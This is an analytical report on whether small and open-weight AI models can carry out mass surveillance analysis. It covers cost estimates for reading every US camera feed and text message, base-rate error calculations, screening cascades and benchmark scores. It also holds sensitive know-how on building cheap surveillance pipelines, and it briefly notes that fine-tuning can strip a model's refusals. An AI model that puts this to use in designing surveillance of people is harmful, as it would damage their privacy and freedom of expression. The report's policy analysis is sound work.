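# Are small and open-weight AI models enough for automated surveillance?

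## What surveillance analysis involves and what is claimed about small models

Automated surveillance is the use of computers to watch people or examine records about them. It has three parts. Collection produces the raw material, such as phone intercepts, camera footage, purchase records and social media posts. Analysis turns that material into something a person can use, such as a label on a message, a list of names, a summary of a week's calls or an alert. Action is what an agency or company does in response, from watching someone more closely to arresting them.

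General-purpose AI models can now do much of the analysis. The developers of the most capable ones restrict how customers may use them for surveillance. Other models, some small enough to run on a desktop computer, are free to download, and their developers cannot see or stop what anyone does with them. The restrictions can achieve less if these models do the analysis well.

### Why analysis was the bottleneck

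In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance in a narrow sense (where people went, whom they talked to, what they bought) from spying, which is about what they said. Phones, payment cards and email services automated this narrow surveillance years ago, but spying stayed slow because someone still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them.

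After the September 2001 attacks, the FBI collected more foreign-language intercepts than its linguists could review. Between fiscal years 2001 and 2003, its electronic collection in languages related mainly to counterterrorism grew by 45 percent. Funding for the language program roughly tripled by 2004, and the number of linguists rose from 883 to 1,214. Even so, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005), linguists had the capacity to review only 76 percent of counterterrorism and counterintelligence intercepts in early fiscal 2004. Auditors calculated that more than 119,000 hours of audio in counterterrorism-related languages had gone unreviewed since the attacks. That total is rough because the FBI's systems could not filter out modem tones and unintelligible sound. Officials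 also said that most of the backlog came from counterintelligence cases. Hiring was slow because vetting eliminated over 90 percent of applicants for contract work and processing the successful ones took about 13 months. Talking Points Memo's *IG Report* describes a later audit, which found that a quarter of the audio files the FBI collected for counterterrorism and counterintelligence between 2003 and 2008 had gone unreviewed.

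The need for staff limits surveillance politically as well as practically. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving a personal view, points out that authoritarian governments have needed large, obedient bureaucracies. East Germany had informants amounting to one percent of its population, in addition to its full-time secret police. People in such jobs can leak, stall or refuse. Software that does the listening removes the backlog and also some of the people who might object to the surveillance.

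### One message, six tasks

In an invented example, an agency intercepts a short voice message in Spanish: "Marta, dile a Iván que la reunión del jueves pasa a la biblioteca de la calle Olmo, a las siete. Que traiga las pancartas."

| Task | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The sound recording | The Spanish text, often with times and speaker labels |
| Translation | The Spanish text | "Marta, tell Iván that Thursday's meeting is moving to the library on Olmo Street, at seven. He should bring the banners." |
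| Sorting | The text and a list of categories | A label such as "planned gathering", sometimes with a score |
| Entity extraction | The text and the kinds of item sought | People: Marta, Iván. Place: library, Olmo Street. Time: Thursday, seven |
| Summarizing | This message and forty others from the same week | "The group has moved its Thursday meeting to a library and is preparing banners." |
| Linking | The extracted names, plus contact lists and subscriber records | A probable identity for "Iván", with a phone number and an address |

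Camera footage first has to be turned into text. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can write a note describing a frame ("two people carrying a rolled banner, 18:52"), and the note can then be sorted and linked in the same way as a message.

None of these tasks is specific to surveillance. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about military uses of language models. When they pressed it on surveillance, its suggestions amounted to common text tasks (summarizing, translation, sentiment analysis) or existing video and network software. They found this the least satisfactory of their conversations, but did not conclude that language models would be useless for surveillance. Businesses already buy most of these functions as standard cloud services.

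Linking for surveillance is the exception. The commercial service that Johansson and Riihonen describe connects a name to its Wikipedia article. Iván has no Wikipedia article, so the agency has to work out which of three Iváns in Marta's contacts the speaker meant. Earlier mistakes add to the problem. If the transcript has "Juan" instead of "Iván", the wrong man ends up on the list even if every later task works perfectly.

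The table leaves out some surveillance work, such as recognizing coded words and hints, which FBI linguists had to do when speakers suspected that someone was listening. If "banners" is code for something else, a correct translation still gets the wrong label. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a more ambitious use, in which a government uses "powerful AI" to list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. He also describes a simpler use, in which a government records conversations in public places and has AI transcribe and interpret them to build a picture of citizens' loyalties. The transcription is close to the tasks in the table, but evidence about those tasks tells us little about how well AI can work out unspoken loyalties.

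### Open, small and frontier models

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or knowledge. Such a model is not necessarily open source, because developers often withhold the training data and code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks models by how accessible they are, from those that outsiders cannot use, through those that customers use over the internet, to those with everything published. Its examples of open-weight models include Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

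A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse and cut a customer off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the company loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. The new holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can improve a model's grasp of a dialect or a filing system, and it can also remove the model's tendency to refuse certain requests. A model that runs locally, on the holder's own machine, doesn't need to send data to anyone else, which appeals to organizations that handle confidential information.

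Researchers disagree on what counts as a small model. *Less Is More* (2026) puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters, *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports upper bounds of 5 to 10 billion, and *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) mentions definitions that reach 24 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes by hardware instead, which is more useful for surveillance because the practical issue is who can afford to run the model. By that test, a small model runs on a single workstation or cheaper hardware, and usually has up to a few tens of billions of parameters.

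A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. The running software and the text in progress need some additional memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model needs four times as much space. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) lists 16.4 gigabytes for Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Storing each parameter in fewer bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but it lets the model fit on an ordinary graphics card or a good laptop. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) includes a much smaller model, with 360 million parameters, that fits in under 0.3 gigabytes. After fine-tuning, it takes about 120 milliseconds on a consumer processor to extract one relation between two entities, such as who works for whom.

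But open-weight models can be large. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors because of the computing power and expertise needed to run them. A national intelligence agency has these resources, but a town police force or a militia probably doesn't, so model size matters a good deal to smaller groups like these.

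Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and most users can reach them only through the developer's servers. Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. That comparison covers only the best models of each kind, so it does not show how far behind a model running on a single workstation would be.

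Frontier gating is the general name for limits on who may use frontier models and for what. It takes several forms:

- Training and filters make the model refuse certain requests.
- Usage terms forbid certain purposes.
- Monitoring leads to account bans.
- Customer checks keep some buyers out from the start.
- Contracts with large customers set specific limits.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US Department of War is an example of the last. According to Barak, it rules out domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of commercially available data about people in the United States, and lets OpenAI keep its own safeguards and engineers in place.

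### How good is good enough

Suppose a program screens 1,000 messages, 10 of which are about planned protests. It flags 8 of those 10, but it also flags 20 messages that have nothing to do with protests, for a total of 28.

- Recall is the share of the items sought that the program found: 8 of 10, or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that it flagged correctly: 8 of 28, or 29 percent.
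- The false-positive rate is the share of irrelevant items that it wrongly flagged: 20 of 990, or about 2 percent.
- The base rate is the share of all the screened messages that concern protests: 10 of 1,000, or 1 percent.

Even with a false-positive rate of 2 percent, most of the messages the program flags are irrelevant, because irrelevant messages so heavily outnumber relevant ones. If the same program runs on 1,000 messages from an activist group's own channel, where 100 concern protests, it flags 80 correctly and about 18 wrongly at the same recall and false-positive rate. Precision rises to 82 percent because a larger share of the messages is relevant.

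Whether such a program is useful depends on who uses it. An analyst who reads 28 messages instead of 1,000 has saved most of a day and missed two items. A prosecutor could hardly treat the same list as evidence. A government mainly trying to frighten people may not care that 20 of the 28 are mistakes, since the harm falls on those wrongly flagged. The sufficiency threshold is the lowest quality at which a model's output on a given task is useful to a given surveillance user, and it can be very low. Much of the FBI's backlog went unheard, so even a poor machine transcript could have been useful.

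Some tasks can also require more than a small model delivers. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a Canadian child welfare agency whose case notes were so sensitive that the researchers used only tools that could run locally, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The tools showed promise for tracking whether families were making progress on the goals in their service plans, but they failed to detect developments that called for a social worker's discretionary judgment, which was where staff most wanted help. Intelligence files differ from case notes, but the same division between routine tracking and judgment probably applies to them.

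The kind of error matters too. *Less Is More* describes small models that cut an answer off halfway, wrap it in stray formatting, or return a well-formed record with the wrong contents. Ordinary software can catch a broken record and try again, but a well-formed record that wrongly puts Iván's meeting on Tuesday goes straight into the database. A user with people checking the output can tolerate more of these errors, though the checking brings back some of the labor the model was supposed to save.

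### The claim, step by step

The case against relying on frontier gating joins three claims that people often run together:

1. **Sufficiency:** small or open-weight models do these tasks well enough for the people who would use them.
2. **Gating:** limits on frontier models therefore do little to reduce surveillance.
3. **Assessment:** anyone judging the risk should therefore examine the whole model ecosystem, meaning all the models an actor could use, open or closed, with the hardware, prices and suppliers that make them usable.

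The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel states the sufficiency and gating claims most clearly in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argues that no agency has had the manpower to watch every camera feed or read every message, and that AI removes that obstacle. If the leading companies refuse to serve a government, he says, it can run an open model "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed". He expected such models by late 2027 or 2028. His argument covers open models of any size and assumes only that the government has a data center.

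The fact that anyone can download a model does not show that it is good enough for surveillance, which requires evidence for each task. Even if small models are good enough for some tasks, that does not settle whether restricting access to frontier models is useful. An agency might sort its messages with a small model and still want a frontier model to reason across thousands of linked records, or to get a system working a year sooner. Barak argues that safeguards can prevent mass surveillance without being perfect, because it has to be done at scale. This is persuasive for customers who stay on a developer's servers, but it does not apply to those who leave. Patel expects open models to fill the gap left by Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance, but he praises the refusal because he thinks it helps to set a norm. Restricting access could therefore have some value even where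 it does not stop anyone from getting the capability.

Even if gating achieves little, assessors should not necessarily turn to the model ecosystem, because models may not be what matters most. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six deployed systems, including license plate readers in the United States and a policing platform in China. It found that pooled administrative data, gaps in regulation, and users who ignored oversight procedures were among the features that enabled authoritarian practices. Even a complete survey of available models would miss all of these. The comparison cannot show how much each feature contributes, because the cases were chosen partly for their public documentation, but it gives reason not to treat surveillance as a problem of models alone.

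The better argument for assessing models together rests on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what its users could already do by other means. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk. An assessor who looks at one release at a time will miss this increase. The argument does not depend on small models being good enough today, so it could be right to assess models together even if small models turn out not to be good enough for most of the tasks in the table.

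## Calculations of cost and error for a whole population

Some kinds of surveillance would fail however good the model was, because they would cost too much or flag too many of the wrong people. Researchers can identify many of these with arithmetic before running a test. In the best-known cost estimate, from March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel calculated that a model could process the footage from every security camera in the United States for about $30 billion a year. He expected the cost to fall tenfold each year after that.

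### Every camera in the United States

Patel multiplied four numbers: 100 million cameras, one frame from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million input tokens. Tokens are the pieces into which a model breaks text, usually one or two per English word, and a vision-language model also turns images into tokens. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens.

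One frame every ten seconds comes to 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame, one camera produces 3.15 billion tokens a year, which cost $315 to process. For 100 million cameras, that is $31.5 billion, so Patel's arithmetic is right.

The model would cost 3.6 cents per camera per hour. A guard who earns $20 an hour and watches 20 screens costs a dollar per camera per hour, about 28 times as much, and probably misses a good deal. The model would still be cheaper even if Patel's figure were ten times too low.

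The total rises and falls in proportion to each input:

| Change to the estimate | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None (Patel's inputs) | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22.1 billion |
| 100,000 cameras | $31.5 million |
| One frame per second | $315 billion |
| One frame per minute | $5.3 billion |
| 250 tokens per frame | $7.9 billion |
| 22 cents per million tokens | $69.4 billion |

A count of 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States is plausible. The research firm IHS Markit put the number at 70 million in 2018, or one for every 4.6 people, according to CBS News. Security World Market's *US video surveillance market on target for 18 billion by 2030* puts shipments at 15.4 million cameras in 2024. At that rate, the country would have 100 million working cameras if each lasted about six and a half years.

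The frame rate matters more, because it determines what the system can do. A car moving at 50 kilometers an hour crosses a 30-meter field of view in about two seconds, so a camera sampled every ten seconds catches roughly one passing car in five. That is enough to notice a crowd forming or a van parked outside a house all afternoon, but it works poorly for following anyone. Sampling every second would catch nearly every car but cost ten times as much.

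A government could also start with far fewer cameras. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026) reports more than 100,000 license plate cameras from the company Flock in the United States. At Patel's rates, using a model to describe the view from that many cameras would cost about $31.5 million a year, which a single large agency could afford.

### What the camera estimate leaves out

Patel priced only the model's input, and output usually costs more per token. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 22 cents per million input tokens and $1.32 per million output tokens, six times as much. If the same ratio held for Patel's model, output would cost 60 cents per million tokens. A one-token label on each frame would then add about $0.2 billion a year, a 50-token note would add $9.5 billion, and a 200-token description would add $38 billion, more than the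 cost of the input.

The system also has to transmit and store the pictures. If a compressed frame takes up 100 kilobytes, each camera sends an average of 80 kilobits per second, which an ordinary internet connection handles easily. But the frames from all the cameras add up to about 31.5 million terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost around $7.6 billion a year. The written notes are about 500 times smaller and would cost about $15 million a year to store. An agency short of money would therefore be tempted to keep the notes and delete the frames, which would leave nobody able to check a disputed note against the picture.

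Access to footage may be the largest omission. Most American cameras belong to businesses, and *U.S. Security Camera Penetration Rate Rivals China's, Report Says* (Security Sales & Integration, 2019) lists the retail and commercial markets as the biggest. Patel points out that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, does not protect data that people share with third parties, and that the government can buy such data in bulk. His examples are banks, phone carriers, internet providers and email services. Footage kept on recorders in small shops would be harder to collect, because the government would have to buy, demand or request it from millions of owners and then connect equipment of many makes and ages.

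Connections break, and people have to fix them. One $150 repair visit per camera per year would add $15 billion, about half of Patel's total. The agency would also need staff to read the alerts and act on them.

### How fast the price falls

Patel assumed that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. His $30 billion figure would then fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

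*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

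That average decline is faster than Patel assumed, but the decline slows over time. When models first reach a given score, the cost of achieving it falls 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Describing a street scene is not a new ability, and Patel started from a cheap open model, so the slower rate probably applies better to cameras.

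*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline using a different method. Zhu linked about 21,000 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores, and estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Prices for the same model fell by only 7 percent a year. Nearly all the savings came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so an agency that kept its old model would have saved little.

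Applied to Patel's $31.5 billion, the different rates give very different bills:

| Assumed fall per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $2.4 billion | $186 million | $1.1 million |
| 10-fold (Patel) | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $3.2 million |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | $6.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $65 million |
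| 40 percent (Zhu, constant capability) | $18.9 billion | $11.4 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 7 percent (Zhu, same model) | $29.4 billion | $27.4 billion | $23.8 billion |

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye measure the cost of a whole answer, which falls if a model needs fewer tokens to produce it. Zhu measures the price of each token. A camera frame needs roughly the same number of input tokens in older and newer models, which favors Zhu's measure. But Zhu averages across all the models on sale, and an agency with a simple task would pick the cheapest one that worked. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above each of two capability cut-offs. It fell by about 37 percent a year for the lower cut-off and 57 percent for the higher, both well short of a tenfold drop.

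Neither study covered the cost of reading images, and how fast costs fall clearly depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and 3.23-fold a year on another. Zhu also found no decline between January and July 2026, the period in which Patel made his forecast.

Patel expected that by 2030 understanding what happens everywhere in the country might cost the government less than remodeling the White House. If token prices fall 4.7-fold a year, running the model would cost tens of millions of dollars by then. But lower token prices would not reduce repair visits, storage or the effort of connecting private cameras. With repairs at $15 billion a year, the total would still be about half of Patel's original figure even if the model were free.

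### Every text message

Text is far cheaper to process than video. If 330 million people each sent 100 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens per message, they would produce 33 billion messages and about a trillion tokens a day. At Patel's price of 10 cents per million tokens, processing all of them with a model would cost about $36 million a year, or 11 cents per person.

A model also needs instructions telling it what to look for. If 200 tokens of instructions go with every message, the total rises to about $277 million, 87 percent of it for the instructions. If the agency put 100 messages under each set of instructions, the total would fall back to about $39 million, but the model might mix up the messages. A five-token label on each message would add another $36 million at the output price assumed above.

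Even the $277 million version costs less than one percent of the camera estimate. The message count would have to be too low by a factor of 100 for the two costs to be comparable.

The calculation covers only messages that the agency already has, and does not address how it would get past encryption. Records that a government already holds avoid this problem. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, host Patrick McKenzie describes the suspicious activity reports that banks send to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. About 4 million arrive each year, and by McKenzie's account almost nobody reads them. If each report runs to 2,000 tokens, a model could read a year's worth for about $800, and twenty years' worth for about $16,000.

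Speech costs more to process because software has to transcribe it first, but transcription has become cheap too. McKenzie mentions a journalist who had every episode of Hillary Clinton's podcast transcribed for less than a dollar.

### Renting and owning

These calculations use a hosting company's price per token. An agency that won't share its data with a host, or that no host will serve, would have to run the model on its own hardware. That could cost more or less than renting, depending mainly on how heavily the agency uses the hardware.

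AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Suppose one costs $30,000, lasts four years and uses $900 of electricity a year. Owning it costs $8,400 a year, which would buy 84 billion tokens from a hosting service at 10 cents per million. Owning is cheaper only if the chip processes more than about 2,700 tokens per second, day and night. A chip that is idle half the time has to run twice as fast the rest of the time to break even.

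An agency could buy the chips it needs to process messages. The version with full instructions requires processing about 88 million tokens per second. Assuming each chip handles 10,000 tokens per second, a rate that varies widely with the model, the agency would need about 8,800 chips, which would cost $264 million to buy. Owning them would cost about $74 million a year, roughly a quarter of the rental bill.

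The cameras would need 10 billion tokens per second and therefore a million such chips, which would cost $30 billion upfront. Epoch AI lists an estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, one family of AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. A government trying to buy a million chips on top of existing demand would wait a long time and drive up the price it paid.

Small users are in a better position, because a police department or private security firm could easily afford its own hardware. A $3,000 workstation that lasts three years and uses $650 of electricity a year costs $1,650 a year. If it processes 2,000 tokens per second, it can keep up with 20 cameras at Patel's sampling rate. A host would charge about $6,300 a year for the same work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed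 the frontier by a year or less on several general benchmarks, so a model that runs on cheap hardware is not necessarily weak.

Text needs even less computing power. If each message takes 120 milliseconds, the time the 360-million-parameter model mentioned earlier took for one relation, a consumer processor can handle 720,000 messages a day. A town of 7,000 people would need one such processor, and the whole country would need about 46,000.

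### A thousand people among 100 million

Cost, then, is not much of an obstacle to reading text. Errors are harder to get around when the people sought are rare.

Suppose a government screens 100 million people for 1,000 members of a clandestine group. If its program has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it finds 900 members and wrongly flags 999,990 of the other 99,999,000 people. Only one flagged person in 1,112 belongs to the group.

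In general, if *r* is recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate:

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny too. Better recall hardly helps. A program that found all 1,000 members would still produce a list that was 99.9 percent wrong. Lowering the false-positive rate does help:

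| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 900 | 999,990 | 0.09 percent (1 in 1,112) |
| 0.1 percent | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9 percent (1 in 112) |
| 0.01 percent | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3 percent (1 in 12) |

For half the flags to be correct, the program could wrongly flag no more than nine innocent people in a million.

At the same error rate, a program that judges messages instead of people produces more false positives, because a person who sends 100 messages a day has 100 chances to be flagged. To keep the daily false-positive rate per person at 1 percent, the program could wrongly flag only about one innocent message in 10,000, assuming that the mistakes are independent. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, it would flag 330 million innocent messages a day.

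The number of reviewers needed also depends on how often the screening runs. If a single pass produces a million flags and each takes ten minutes to review, about 100 full-time reviewers could go through the list in a year. If the program produced a million new flags every day, the government would need 38,000 reviewers.

An agency can set a stricter threshold to reduce false flags, but this also lowers recall. Suppose the system then finds only 300 of the 1,000 members but wrongly flags only one innocent person in 100,000. The list would have 300 correct names and about 1,000 wrong ones, so 23 percent of it would be correct. It would be useless for finding the whole group but might be very useful to an investigator who needs a first lead into it.

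Prior suspicion changes the result even more. With 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds that someone belongs to the group by 90. For a random person in this example, the odds rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If investigators already have reason to put the chance at 10 percent, the same flag raises it to 91 percent. A program that is nearly useless for searching a population can therefore still be quite informative about a suspect.

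### Screening in stages

In a cascade, a cheap filter screens everything and passes a fraction to a more expensive check. This reduces both the cost and the number of false flags.

The savings can be very large when the first filter is simple. An article republished by O'Reilly estimates the cost of checking a million long documents a day for Social Security numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5 would cost nearly $6 million a year, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano about $230,000. A one-line pattern search on a cheap server would do it for a few hundred dollars. The pattern search works because Social Security numbers have a fixed format. An agency looking for protest plans, which have no fixed format, would need a language model somewhere in the cascade.

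Many cameras already have a built-in first filter. The ACLU reports that most commercial surveillance cameras include some form of video analytics, although older versions recognize only a narrow set of objects and often perform poorly. If such a filter passed on only the 5 percent of frames in which something relevant was happening, Patel's cost estimate would fall from $31.5 billion to about $1.6 billion.

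For text, McKenzie suggests in the Complex Systems episode that a model could translate everything and send perhaps the most interesting 0.1 percent to a human translator to check the nuances. Of 33 billion messages a day, that is 33 million. If a person can read 1,000 a day, the agency would need 33,000 readers, about 27 times the number of linguists the FBI had in 2004. A stronger model would therefore have to filter the first model's selections before people read them. At $1.20 per million tokens, roughly the price in the GPT-5 example, it could examine those 33 million messages with 2,000 tokens of context each for about $29 million a year. Sending every message directly to the stronger model would cost $3.3 billion.

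The effect on errors depends on whether the stages make the same mistakes. In the search for 1,000 people, suppose each stage has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate:

| Stages | Correct flags | False flags if errors are independent | False flags if each later stage removes only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 999,990 | 999,990 |
| Two | 810 | 10,000 | 499,995 |
| Three | 729 | 100 | 249,998 |

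Three stages turn an almost entirely wrong list into one that is 88 percent correct if their errors are independent, but the list is still 99.7 percent wrong if the errors are strongly shared. Two language models reading the same sarcastic message are likely to misread it in the same way, so the real result is probably closer to the shared-error figures in the right-hand column unless a later stage looks at different evidence, such as travel or payment records.

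Each stage also misses some of the people sought, and later stages cannot recover them. After three stages, the government has missed 271 of the 1,000.

### Who can use a list that is mostly wrong

A court decides whether a particular person did a particular thing. Civil cases usually require that the claim be more likely true than not, and criminal convictions require much stronger proof. A flag that is right once in 1,112 times falls far short of both standards, as does one that is right once in 12.

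A flag can harm people long before a court sees it. OPB's *Under surveillance* shows an officer confronting Chrisanna Elser, a Colorado resident, based on camera records. When Elser asked to see the video, the officer said she could if she went to court. Elser was shocked at how heavily he relied on the digital evidence. Legal standards protect people less if the police already treat the record as proof when they come to the door.

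An intelligence agency can use a less accurate list than a court can, because it can check leads quietly and drop most of them. The list is useful to the agency if it saves more work than it creates. Reviewing 10,900 names to find 900 members of a clandestine group might well be worth the effort. Reviewing a million might be too, if a quick check of each name takes ten minutes and the group is dangerous enough.

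A state that wants to intimidate its population can tolerate even more errors. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a taxonomy of language-model risks that includes automated classification of dissent and the resulting "chilling effects", in which people censor themselves because they think someone is watching. In the example above, a dissident has a 90 percent chance of being flagged and a conformist a 1 percent chance. Anyone who wants to stay off the list has a strong reason to conform, even though nearly everyone on it was flagged by mistake.

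Errors still harm such a state. If the false-positive rate approaches the recall, conforming no longer protects anyone, and people have less reason to conform. Punishing a million loyal citizens also makes enemies and takes up police time. If the state wants to find the 900 actual dissidents, it has to separate them from the false positives, like anyone else. But it can choose responses that take little effort, such as a warning or a refused permit, and these require little certainty.

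Some users barely face the base-rate problem. McKenzie describes a government that already dislikes a man named Bob and asks a model to find the most damaging things he has ever said. An official can check the results in an afternoon and discard the mistakes. If the model misses half of Bob's damaging statements, the other half may still be enough.

### How far the arithmetic goes

These calculations are most useful when no reasonable change to the inputs would alter the conclusion. Reading the nation's text messages, for example, would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which a large state could afford under any reasonable assumptions. The camera total is less certain, because the frame rate alone can move it from $5 billion to $315 billion and the costs of access are guesses. We also can't infer the cost of 10 billion tokens per second from posted prices, because an order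 that large would affect the market.

The error calculations give the number of false flags if the false-positive rate is 1 percent, but the actual rate has to come from tests on text, speech and video. Precision figures from most tests do not apply to a real population, because the tests contain a far higher share of positive cases. Recall and false-positive rates apply better, provided the test material resembles what the agency would collect and the people it watches do not change how they talk.

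A test has to be large to show whether a program is accurate enough to look for rare targets. If the program makes no mistakes on *n* innocent cases, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 percent therefore takes about 30,000 innocent cases without an error. Showing that it is below nine in a million, the rate at which half the flags would be correct, takes more than 330,000.

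## Tests on text and speech

As of 2026, small models sort ordinary text into a few clear categories almost as well as large commercial models. A small model trained on examples of one task can even outperform a large model given only instructions. Small models fall further behind on rare categories and disguised language, which are often what an intelligence agency cares about most. Nearly all the evidence comes from written text, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an agency would lose by starting from recorded speech.

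### How to read the scores

Most of these tests report an F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower of precision and recall. The protest filter described earlier has an F1 of 0.42 on the general messages and 0.81 on the activist group's channel, simply because relevant messages are more common there. F1 is therefore a fair way to compare two models on the same texts, but a poor guide to how well either would find something rarer.

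For tasks with several categories, researchers often use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. This gives a category with five examples as much weight as one with five hundred.

### Sorting from instructions alone

The simplest way to sort text with a language model is to describe the categories and ask for a label. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, May 2026) compared nine models in this way on 34 political science tasks, most with 500 texts each. Five were open-weight models with 14 to 31 billion parameters, running on a single MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory, and four were commercial services.

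Several of the tasks resemble surveillance. The models had to judge whether a statement supported Donald Trump, what form a protest took, and whether a news article was about political conflict.

| Model | Where it ran | Mean F1 (34 tasks) | Mean accuracy (33 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's service | 0.668 | 77.7 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's service | 0.660 | 77.5 percent |
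| Gemma 4 31B | Laptop | 0.648 | 77.0 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's service | 0.647 | 77.2 percent |
| Gemma 4 26B | Laptop | 0.639 | 76.2 percent |
| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI's service | 0.632 | 74.8 percent |
| Mistral Small 24B | Laptop | 0.629 | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen3 14B | Laptop | 0.608 | 74.9 percent |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Laptop | 0.593 | 74.4 percent |

The best laptop model trailed the best commercial one by 0.02. On 9 of the 34 tasks, at least one laptop model matched or beat every commercial model.

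Performance depended far more on the task than on the model. The top F1 was 0.95 for judging whether tweets supported Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the Supreme Court, but only 0.46 for identifying populist rhetoric in Italian manifestos. The best model was much better at sorting protests by form (an F1 of 0.97 across seven categories) than by what the protesters demanded (0.46 across 28 categories).

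Commercial models led by more on harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, which had few categories and short instructions, the best commercial model averaged 0.740 and the best laptop model 0.735. On the most complex tasks, the best commercial model averaged 0.605 and the best laptop model 0.555. Hilbig picked the best model for each task after seeing the results. An agency could do this only if it had its own labeled examples. Some of the texts come from public datasets that the models may have seen in training, so all the scores could be somewhat too high.

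The laptop was also reasonably fast. Gemma 4 26B took about seven minutes to label 500 texts, or roughly 100,000 a day. At 100 messages per person per day, one laptop could keep up with about 1,000 people. Using a laptop would save little money, since GPT-5.4 nano labeled all 16,425 texts for about $4. The main advantage for an agency would be that no company sees the messages.

Hilbig also tested bundling several texts under one set of instructions, which greatly lowered the earlier cost estimate for reading a whole country's messages. With ten texts at a time, F1 barely changed on average, but some combinations of model and task failed. Gemma 4 26B returned unusable answers for 72 percent of a set of Mexican information requests, and in a separate check GPT-5.5 did so for 68 percent of news stories about protests. The lower estimate would therefore hold only for tasks where bundling works.

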